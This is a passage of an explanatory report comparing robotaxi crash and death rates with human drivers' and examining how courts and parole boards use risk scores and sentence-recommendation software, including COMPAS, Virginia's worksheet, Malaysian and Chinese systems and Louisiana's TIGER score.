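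Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. The software can avoid running a red light, but it has less influence over whether the driver behind hits the car. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Even if robotaxis brake oddly, this hasn't led to more rear-end crashes than human drivers have.

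### Why deaths are harder to compare

People die in crashes so rarely, per mile, that even a dangerous fleet can go a long way without killing anyone. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. It used a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of seeing no deaths is:

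chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles)

The chance that a fleet with the national average death rate would have no deaths falls to 5% when that rate multiplied by the miles driven equals about 3. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than the national average. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 580 million if there are two.

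Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, and at 50 million miles a quarter it must have passed 275 million in July. Passing the test also requires that nobody has died. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of Level 4 vehicles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's figures since then combine deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

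This comparison also depends on the benchmark. RAND's rate counts people killed on every kind of road. On the city streets in the IIHS study, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crash over the 50 million miles in the study, so Waymo's clean record to 2024 was weak evidence. But using that rate would cut the distance needed for a proper comparison of deaths from 275 million miles to about 136 million. Such a comparison may be possible sooner if Waymo publishes deaths separately.

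Waymo cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran the simulation itself, and simulated crashes leave out anything the modellers didn't think of.

### Tesla's zero injuries

Tesla's record is much shorter. Its robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin by February 2026, two of which involved minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, that they crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers.

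That estimate includes minor crashes that few people would report, a problem the IIHS study tried to fix. In one of them, a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph. If only 22% of the crashes were reportable, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had about three such crashes in 800,000 miles, close to the human rate in Austin. A rate based on three crashes is very uncertain. The cars may also have done worse if they hadn't had safety monitors on board.

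In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI made the more favourable claim that the cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). According to a calculation on the blog Live in the Future, a human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same result.

By October the distance was eight times as long. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes Tesla's safety report on 3.11 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Tesla claims that there were no injuries, no airbags inflated, and no pedestrians or cyclists were hit. It also estimates how human drivers would have done over the same distance. The last column of the table uses the formula from the section on deaths.

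| Outcome | Tesla's cars | Human drivers, by Tesla's estimate | Chance that human drivers would also have had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with injuries | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collisions in which an airbag inflated | 0 | 4.1 | 2% |
| Collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The zero therefore means very little for pedestrians and cyclists. The zero for injuries, which looks impressive, depends on Tesla's rule of including an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. The rule excludes one crash Tesla mentions, in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone in the third vehicle went to hospital. Waymo would have counted that crash, because it counts an injury to anyone in a crash involving its car. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and in most of those in the IIHS data the other driver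 hit the Waymo, so Tesla's rule would make Waymo's record look much better too.

The answer changes considerably if we count that one case and use the IIHS rate for Austin, where Tesla drove about two-thirds of its miles. Human drivers would have had about 4.4 injury crashes over the same distance. Their chance of having one or none would have been about 7%, which is too high to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard. This test is harsh on Tesla because the IIHS rate leaves out unreported injury crashes. Tesla's driverless cars may well injure people less often than human drivers do, but it is too early to be confident. The distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths, since at RAND's rate human drivers would have caused 0.03 deaths over it.

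The total also leaves out miles in which Tesla's software drove with an employee on board. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) notes that the San Francisco Bay Area is missing because the law there requires a safety driver. The starting date excludes both early injury crashes in Austin, which happened with monitors present. Leaving these miles out is reasonable in a report about driverless cars, but it means the total doesn't represent the whole programme. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports a larger figure that Tesla announced on 2 December without saying whether it included supervised driving. It probably did, because Tesla's driverless counter stood at 3.6 million on 25 October, and to reach 10 million by 2 December the fleet would have had to drive more than twice as many miles a day as it had in October.

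Speed may explain part of the result, because Tesla's driverless cars keep to slow streets. The median speed in 43 of its robotaxi crash reports was about 1 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. A car at 45 mph has more than three times the energy of the same car at 25 mph, so people are much less likely to get hurt on slow streets, whoever is driving. Tesla's estimates for human drivers are therefore too high unless they come from streets just as slow. Of the Cybercab's eight reported crashes, the four driverless ones happened at about 5 mph or less. Both crashes with injuries happened in supervised tests, which also included a collision on a Philadelphia freeway at about 53 mph. The supervised and driverless crashes differed in driver and road as well as speed, so they don't show how a driverless Cybercab would do on a freeway.

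Waymo's results depend less on slow streets, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. Almost half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the data on miles driven at each speed limit needed to adjust for this.

### What outsiders can check

Critics quoted by Quartz want more independent studies, because most of the data come from Waymo or from research it took part in. The IIHS study is only partly independent. Its researchers don't work for Waymo and did their own counting, but they relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Two of them had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. The study is still a preprint, though it has been submitted to a journal.

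Waymo can reasonably reply that the law requires it to report its crashes, and that anyone can download the data behind its figures and repeat the calculation. The insurance study provides a different check, because other people file the claims and Waymo can't leave them out. Studies using police reports, insurance claims and hand-sorted crash descriptions all find large reductions, which is reassuring because these studies have different weaknesses.

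Outsiders can check much less of other companies' data. Nearly all the crash descriptions that the IIHS researchers read were redacted, some completely. Tesla used to withhold its descriptions as "confidential business information" (Fortune, 2026). The descriptions it released in May 2026 covered 17 crashes, all with a safety monitor aboard (Electrek), at an average speed of 5.9 mph (EVWire). In some, another driver hit a stationary Tesla. Until the release, nobody outside the company could distinguish those crashes from software failures, and the secrecy may have hurt Tesla's reputation as much as it protected it.

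Since June 2025, NHTSA has set a minimum level of damage for reports, which removes many trivial ones. Teoh and colleagues also want NHTSA to forbid companies from blacking out whole descriptions, and to require monthly mileage by location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised miles. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The study supports his point, since its crash data end in December 2024 and it was published 19 months later, when Waymo had driven more than four times as many miles as the study covers.

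## Risk scores and recommended sentences in court

Most court software is far simpler than the software in a driverless car, and a person nearly always makes the final decision. Some programs, such as COMPAS, produce risk scores, while systems in Malaysia and China recommend the sentence itself. Judges follow some of this advice but ignore much of it, so its measured effect on their decisions has mostly been modest. In Louisiana, however, a law lets a score rule out thousands of prisoners for parole before the parole board considers them.

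### From the questionnaire to the judge

To use COMPAS, software sold by the American company Equivant, an officer enters the defendant's criminal record and asks him a long list of questions about work, education, housing, drugs, friends and attitudes. The software combines some of the answers into scores from 1 to 10, with separate scales for any new offence and for a violent one. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group. A 7 means he falls in the seventh tenth of that group, not that he has a 70% chance of being arrested again.

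In Wisconsin, one of the states that use COMPAS at sentencing, the officer adds the scores to the pre-sentence report, which the judge and the lawyers read before the hearing. They can see the scores but not the formula, which Equivant keeps secret. Even so, Wisconsin's highest court has allowed judges to consider the scores, as long as the scores don't determine the sentence.

The probation service in England and Wales uses OASys, the Offender Assessment System. A probation officer interviews the offender, reads the records and grades problems such as unstable housing or drug misuse, typically from 0 (no problem) to 2 (a serious one). OASys formulas combine some of these grades with age, sex and criminal history to give a percentage chance of reoffending. The officer separately uses professional judgement to rate how much serious harm the offender might do. The pre-sentence report draws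 on both and proposes a sentence, which the court can reject. Many reports are short or spoken and are based on less than a full OASys assessment.

In both systems, a person supplies much of the information the formula uses. An officer who grades a drug problem as 2 instead of 1 can change the score, and the judge sees only the result.

### Fixed formulas and machine learning

Courts and parole boards use risk scores for three decisions. At a bail hearing, the court decides whether someone who has not been convicted should wait for trial in jail, and the main concern is whether they will flee or be arrested again. At sentencing, the judge must also consider punishment. A parole board decides whether to release someone who has served part of a sentence. A tool that helps with one of these decisions may not help with the others.

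| Tool | Decision | How it produces a result |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA), United States | Bail | Adds fixed points for nine factors |
| COMPAS, United States | Bail and sentencing, among others | Apparently a weighted sum of factors |
| OASys, England and Wales | Sentencing, prison and probation | An officer's grades plus fixed statistical formulas |
| Virginia's risk worksheet | Sentencing | Adds fixed points |
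| Pennsylvania parole board's tool | Parole | Machine learning |

Developers usually calculate the points from past cases and then leave them unchanged. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of research on AI and judges, found only one criminal risk tool in real use that relies on advanced machine learning. That tool, used in Pennsylvania, combines many decision trees that a computer has learned from past cases, while the others can be called "AI" only in a loose sense.

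More complicated methods may add little. Machine learning helps most with images, sound and text, which contain patterns that nobody could write down as a list of points. A risk tool usually has only a few facts to work with, such as age, criminal history and employment. Simulations have given conflicting results on whether machine learning predicts crime from these facts better than older methods do.

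### Virginia's recommendations for low-risk offenders

Virginia introduced its worksheet statewide in 2003 to keep some people out of prison. It applies to drug, fraud and larceny offenders for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. Court staff add up points for facts such as age, sex, employment and previous convictions. If the total is low enough, the worksheet recommends an alternative such as probation, which the judge can reject.

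Youth adds a lot of points because young people reoffend more often. Suppose the cut-off is 35 points, and the worksheet adds 12 points for being 20 years old and 2 for being 45. If two men convicted of theft have identical records worth 28 points, the 20-year-old scores 40 and gets no recommendation, while the 45-year-old scores 30 and gets one. Many judges, by contrast, have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard a 20-year-old as less to blame.

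In a 2024 paper, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that once judges had the scores, defendants with higher scores received longer sentences than before and those with lower scores received shorter ones. They found no robust fall in reoffending, partly because judges kept giving young defendants lighter sentences despite their high scores. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

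The judges' decisions may reflect their views about punishment as well as any errors in prediction. A judge who gives a high-risk 19-year-old a short sentence may agree that he will probably reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed every recommendation, the largest change would have been more imprisonment of people under 23.

Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho of Tulane University reaches a more favourable conclusion from more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Their jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average. Ho also found that the recommendations narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences.

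The two studies seem to disagree about time behind bars largely because they answer different questions. Ho's figures describe people who received a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac agree with Ho about the low-risk group, but they also looked at high scorers and found longer sentences for them alongside the shorter ones for low scorers. Someone who reads only Ho's result could easily miss that other defendants were worse off.

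The difference over race probably has a similar explanation. Ho compared Black and white offenders with similar risk scores whom the worksheet had recommended for an alternative. The Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive one, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scheme changed the racial gap across the state. Both results could be true if judges were already harsher on Black defendants before 2003. Both studies also found that judges depart from the worksheet in ways that disadvantage Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac did find that Black defendants' sentences rose relative to white defendants' in the courts that appeared to use the scores most.

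They do conflict over reoffending. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces it, because about 14% of low-risk offenders reoffended when the judge accepted the recommendation, compared with 25.7% when the judge chose incarceration. But the judges didn't choose at random, and they may have jailed people who had made threats or shown no remorse, facts the worksheet leaves out. Those people might have reoffended more often whatever their sentence. Jail may also have made some of them more likely to reoffend. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

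Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that full compliance would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people imprisoned, with slightly more reoffending. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that jailed people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had jailed the more dangerous people at each score, the true increase in reoffending would be larger. Even so, Virginia's legislature was looking for roughly this trade-off, a small rise in crime in return for less imprisonment.

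### Broward County before and after COMPAS

Bahl, Topaz and colleagues made a similar comparison for COMPAS, whose accuracy and racial error rates have been in dispute since 2016. For *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a study in the UCLA Law Review, they collected more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, adopted the tool. They used a causal diagram, a map of which factors might influence others, to decide what to adjust for.

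People whom COMPAS rated low-risk were much less likely to be locked up as part of their sentence than comparable people had been before COMPAS was introduced, and people rated high-risk were much more likely. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened.

A risk tool can lower confinement rates for both Black and white defendants while widening the gap between them. Suppose, as an invented example, that courts confined 50% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants before adopting the tool. Afterwards, they confine 20% of people rated low-risk and 70% of people rated high-risk, whatever their race. If half of the Black defendants and 80% of the white defendants are rated low-risk, and the rest high-risk, the confinement rates fall to 45% and 30%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 15, even though judges treat people with the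 same score identically.

These effects are larger than most studies find, and there are two reasons to be cautious about them. First, other things may have changed in Broward's courts at the same time, and Bahl and colleagues describe their findings as potential associations. Second, Broward used COMPAS mainly for bail, so a low score may have helped a defendant wait for trial at home, keep a job and look like a good candidate for probation at sentencing. In that case the score would have changed the sentence even if the judge ignored it.

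### The effect on judges in general

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. The best evidence is the first randomised field trial, which gave judges the PSA's recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing people did not differ significantly from the rates in cases without recommendations.

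A judge who would have released a defendant anyway still counts as following a recommendation to release him, so the 70% may overstate the recommendations' influence. With 1,891 cases, the trial would probably have detected a large effect but could have missed a small one. It studied bail decisions, so it can't settle what happens at sentencing.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. The review cites an analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. The reduction in incarceration is larger than Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest when they call both reductions small. If courts would otherwise have incarcerated half of the defendants, 37% lower odds would bring the share down to about 39%. The figure still deserves less weight because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

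In a laboratory experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. They were not judges and did not have to answer to victims, prosecutors or the press. The review is also mostly about the United States and is not presented as exhaustive. "Modest so far" seems a fair summary of its findings, as long as the tool only advises.

### Malaysia's recommended sentences

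Malaysia's AI sentencing system recommends a specific sentence, whereas a risk score leaves the judge to decide how the risk should affect the sentence. Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), part of a University of Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, traces the system to the states of Sabah and Sarawak on the island of Borneo. A magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu first used it in February 2020, in drug cases, and in July 2021 the judiciary announced a phased introduction in lower courts on the Malay Peninsula.

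The judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs. The system compares these with past cases from Sabah and Sarawak and recommends a sentence or a range. Malaysia has told the United Nations that the recommendation is a "non-binding guideline".

The system estimates what sentence courts have usually imposed, whereas COMPAS estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its accuracy is therefore only a measure of how well it matches past sentences, not of whether those sentences were right. It may help if two magistrates would otherwise treat the same offence very differently. But if courts used to be harsher on foreigners or the unemployed, a system that takes nationality and occupation into account may repeat the pattern.

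| Case | Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denis (2020), 0.01 grams of methamphetamine | 10 months in prison | The magistrate imposed 12 months; the High Court reduced the sentence |
| Adrian Kheung Peng Yin (2021), causing hurt | A fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | The magistrate imposed 1,800 ringgit |
| Sukerdi bin Damit (2025), 0.07 grams of methamphetamine | 10 months in prison | The magistrate imposed 10 months; the High Court upheld it |

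In the Denis case, the magistrate explained that a longer sentence would warn other offenders. The High Court then cut the sentence without giving a reason, so nobody can tell whether it thought the magistrate should have followed the system's recommendation or disagreed with both the magistrate and the system. Other magistrates would have learned from an explanation how much weight to give the recommendations.

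Three cases are far too few to show how often Malaysian courts follow the system, but in two of them the magistrate imposed a much harsher sentence than it recommended. The system also recommended the same 10 months in both drug cases, although one involved seven times as much methamphetamine as the other. A difference in the men's criminal records might explain that.

Defence lawyers need this information to challenge a recommendation. A Sabah court used the tool to help sentence a client of the lawyer Hamid Ismail, who was uneasy that courts were using it before lawyers, judges and the public fully understood it, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*.

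### China's courts

China has experimented with sentencing software for longer. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* dates the first attempt to 2006, when a district court in Shandong province introduced a program it had developed with a technology company. Several systems now recommend sentences, though their other functions vary.

The 206 System, which the Shanghai High People's Court built with the company iFlyTek, began as a tool for checking evidence. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution service and police advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards. The software checks whether each required piece of evidence is in the file, identifies the legal issues and recommends applicable laws. It also learns from the punishments in past judgments and suggests a sentence. Other provinces have adopted similar systems from iFlyTek.

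Xiao Baogong compares the facts of a case with earlier judgments and suggests a sentence to prosecutors and judges. A simpler type of program, used in several places, works like a lookup table. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects facts such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in similar cases.

Judges may disregard any of these suggestions. In 2022, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued guidance that allows AI to assist judges but not to replace their discretion. The guidance also aims for AI to fully support judicial work by 2030.

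A system in China's Jiangsu province predicts the sentence, compares it with the one the judge gives, and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. The warning could catch a careless mistake or a corrupt favour, but it also creates extra work only for judges who disagree with the software. Even without a warning, a suggested sentence may anchor the decision, and researchers have tested this possibility on Chinese prosecutors.

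Heavy caseloads add to the pressure. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up from 495 the year before. The Shenzhen court attributes the increase to an assistant based on large language models, which covers 85 procedures from filing to document preparation in civil, administrative and criminal cases.

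The court reported this figure about its own system, and it covers far more than sentencing. It doesn't show that AI caused the whole increase or that the quality of decisions held up. Over about 250 working days, 744 cases is three a day, compared with two in 2024. Judges might have as much time to think as before if the software saved an hour of typing per case. Otherwise, they have less time to notice when a draft or a suggested sentence is wrong.

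### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana has gone further than any of these courts, though in parole rather than sentencing, by letting a computerised risk score called TIGER make prisoners ineligible for parole. ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom, investigated the change in 2025. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

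TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. With a $1.75 million federal grant, the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it to decide which prisoners most needed counselling, treatment or job training. Its factors include a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, but not any efforts to reform in prison. In 2021, LSU described later versions that its researchers were checking with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, so TIGER appears to be the older kind of risk score.

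The parole board began considering the score in 2018, as one factor among many. In 2021 it unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same moderate rating as Alexander and a similar record, after his warden praised his efforts. Almost four years later, Allen was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. Many people rated a moderate risk never reoffend, so his case doesn't prove the score wrong. But excluding everyone with that rating from parole also excludes the people who would not reoffend.

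The board has had no such choice since August 2024. Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions for granting parole, including a low-risk rating from a validated tool approved by the corrections secretary. The official summary describes no ban on applying, but the effect is the same in practice, because at least 70 hearings were cancelled over risk scores between August and mid-December 2024. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some would not have been eligible for parole anyway.

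In Louisiana, a moderate risk rating rules out parole for an otherwise eligible prisoner, and no board member looks at the case. A prisoner with a low rating gets only a hearing, and the board must then vote unanimously to grant parole. Autonomous breast-screening software makes the final decision only on scans it finds clear, whereas Louisiana automates refusals, which do the most harm to the person concerned when they are wrong.

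The corrections department declined ProPublica's interview requests and did not answer its questions about the tool. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said in a statement that the governor's reforms would improve public safety. Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the law, told a committee in 2024 that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. But the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023, according to its own reports.

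A better argument for the law would be that formulas often predict more accurately than parole boards, as the old Pennsylvania study found. That is a reason to give the score weight, but it doesn't justify letting a moderate score outweigh everything a prisoner has done since, or setting the cut-off where it is. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to exclude prisoners from parole automatically.

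Far fewer people have received parole since then. The figures in the table come from Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026), except for the last row, which is the second row divided by the first.

| | Two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office | His first two years, from January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
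| Paroled per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

TIGER can't account for all of this. If the board had gone on granting parole at the old rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases instead of 185. The law now requires unanimous votes, and Landry has appointed five of the seven board members. The fall in hearings also has several causes, including a new rule that prisoners must go three years without a serious disciplinary offence. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says reforms in 2017 had already released many of the easier cases, leaving a larger share of violent and sexual offenders. Nobody outside the state government can say how much difference the score made without a count of the prisoners it alone excluded.

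According to Verite News' *Louisiana made it nearly impossible to get parole*, Landry also set aside the state's restrictions for undocumented immigrants so that the state could release them for deportation.

Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the rule might violate the US Constitution, which forbids states from making a punishment harsher after the crime. The rule still appeared to be in force in May 2026, when Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm. They cited a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the state's parole changes will double its prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. TIGER's share of that growth should shrink over time, because Louisiana Legislature's *Act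 6 (HB 9)* (2024) abolished parole, with a few exceptions, for crimes committed from August 2024 onwards.

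## Testing sentencing tools for accuracy and fairness

Prisoners in Louisiana can lose the chance of parole because of their TIGER rating, so it matters how often such ratings are wrong. Researchers test risk tools by comparing their scores with later arrests or convictions, which most of the tools predict better than chance but still with many mistakes. This method can't show whether a sentence was right, because court records don't show what the correct sentence would have been.

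### What court records can show

Researchers typically test a tool by following people for a few years after their release and counting how many reoffend. But they can count only reoffending that the police or a court recorded, usually as a new arrest. Suppose two districts each release 1,000 people, and 500 in each commit a new crime. If the police catch 60% of the offenders in one district and 40% in the other, the records will list 300 reoffenders in the first and 200 in the second. A tool that rated people from the first district as riskier would look accurate, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

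A conviction is better evidence of a crime than an arrest, but it takes longer, and the delay can distort test results. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that slow courts sometimes send people back to prison for crimes they committed before their first term. A test that counted every return to prison would record these people as reoffenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as missing a court date, which depend less on the police. Those outcomes are useful for bail decisions, but a judge passing sentence wants to know the risk of new crimes.

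Researchers cannot observe what a prisoner would have done if free, so they have to make assumptions about it, as Stevenson and Doleac did in their study of Virginia.

Researchers can check a sentencing tool's forecasts of rearrest against who is actually rearrested, but they have no outcome that shows whether a sentence was right. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle whether a burglary deserves six months or two years. Past sentences don't settle it either, because they may have been too harsh or too lenient.

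### Untrained people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had no legal training. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) adds that two facts, age and number of previous convictions, were enough to match COMPAS, which uses more than a hundred.

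Both results are less impressive than they seem, because always predicting no new arrest would have been right for about 52% of the defendants.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, with 64% accuracy for the participants and 65% for COMPAS. They suspected that the original design had made the participants more accurate by telling them after every answer whether it was right. Judges rarely get such feedback, because some outcomes take years to appear and many are never reported to them.

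Lin and colleagues therefore withheld the feedback from some participants and added other tasks. One was to predict which defendants would be arrested for violent crime, and only 11% were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it 60%. The participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

COMPAS was right 89% of the time here, no better than a rule predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime. Comparing how well each method ranks people by risk is more useful. Lin and colleagues tested another common tool, the LSI-R, using data on people from a southwestern state, 9% of whom went back to prison. They gave some participants ten extra facts about each person, including details about employment and drinking. The half that these participants rated riskiest included 58% of the people who went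 back to prison, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own formula.

The participants weren't judges, however, and every fact they saw was relevant. Judges also hear lawyers' arguments and victims' statements, and watch how the defendant behaves. Some of this might improve their forecasts and some might mislead them, so the experiments don't show how well judges predict.

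Reviews of risk tools usually report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen person who didn't reoffend. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a review of six bail tools found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, and a review of sentencing tools found 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks three in ten such pairs the wrong way round. It could help a probation service decide which half of a large group to supervise more closely, but its score is weak evidence about a single defendant.

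*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites research on data from Florida and Kentucky in which simple models, some short enough to fit on one page, outperformed COMPAS. The research also found that models transferred badly between jurisdictions and needed retraining on local data.

### The New York bail simulation

The strongest case for using algorithms concerns bail. *From Arraignment to Resolution* describes a simulation that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, based on 758,027 New York City cases. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Bail suits this kind of test because punishment isn't supposed to affect the decision.

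The researchers also found a way to account for jailed defendants without guessing what most of them would have done if released. In their data, cases went to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. The two judges' defendants should be alike, so the researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have the model choose the ten riskiest to jail. Because all 90 were released, the researchers can count how many of the remaining 80 missed court and compare that with the number for the strict judge's 80. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to guess what would have happened, and they tried several assumptions.

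According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without raising crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk, when they could have started with the riskiest. Judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk defendants who faced minor charges and jailing low-risk defendants who faced serious ones.

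Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Letting a model make the decisions where those errors occur improved the results, but letting it make every decision did so only under some assumptions about how to weigh jail against misconduct.

Kleinberg's model was also more sophisticated than the points systems that most courts use. When Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with the PSA, a bail tool used in courts, the PSA's recommendations had a higher false positive rate than the judges' decisions. The simulated gains also depend on judges following the model, and judges often depart from the advice they get. The result doesn't apply to sentencing, where a judge may have good reasons to imprison someone who is unlikely to reoffend.

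### A 2026 test in Catalonia

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and judges consider the resulting evaluations when deciding on parole. Singh and Castillo tested it on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. They counted people as reoffenders if a court sent them back to prison for a new crime within five years, which happened to 29% of the group.

They compared RisCanvi with two alternatives they had trained on earlier releases. One was CatBoost, a machine-learning method that an outside audit had recommended. The other was a set of 78 simple points scores, and each prisoner received his lowest score from the set.

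| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Lowest of 78 points scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 12.1% | 31.1% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 27.8% |
| Largest gap in false positive rate between groups (by age, sex and nationality) | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 0.5 points |

RisCanvi has the highest accuracy, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right about 71% of the time, and RisCanvi comes close to doing that. By a rough calculation from these percentages, it flagged about 155 people, about 70 of them wrongly, and missed about 460 of the 545 reoffenders. The points scores missed about 170 reoffenders but wrongly flagged about 370 people.

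Part of this difference may come from the choice of cut-off, and we can't tell from these figures how much would remain if RisCanvi used a lower one. Singh and Castillo designed the best-performing alternative themselves and tested it only on past data.

The 78 points scores are about equally accurate, so officials could defend choosing any of them, but the scores sometimes rate the same person differently. Two scores picked at random gave the same rating to 91% of people. For about 30% of people, mostly those near the cut-off, at least one score gave a different rating from the others, so their rating depended partly on which score officials chose. Singh and Castillo would give each person the lowest of their 78 ratings, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. They accept that this would miss some reoffenders whom a stricter rule would catch.

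### ProPublica's analysis and the developer's reply

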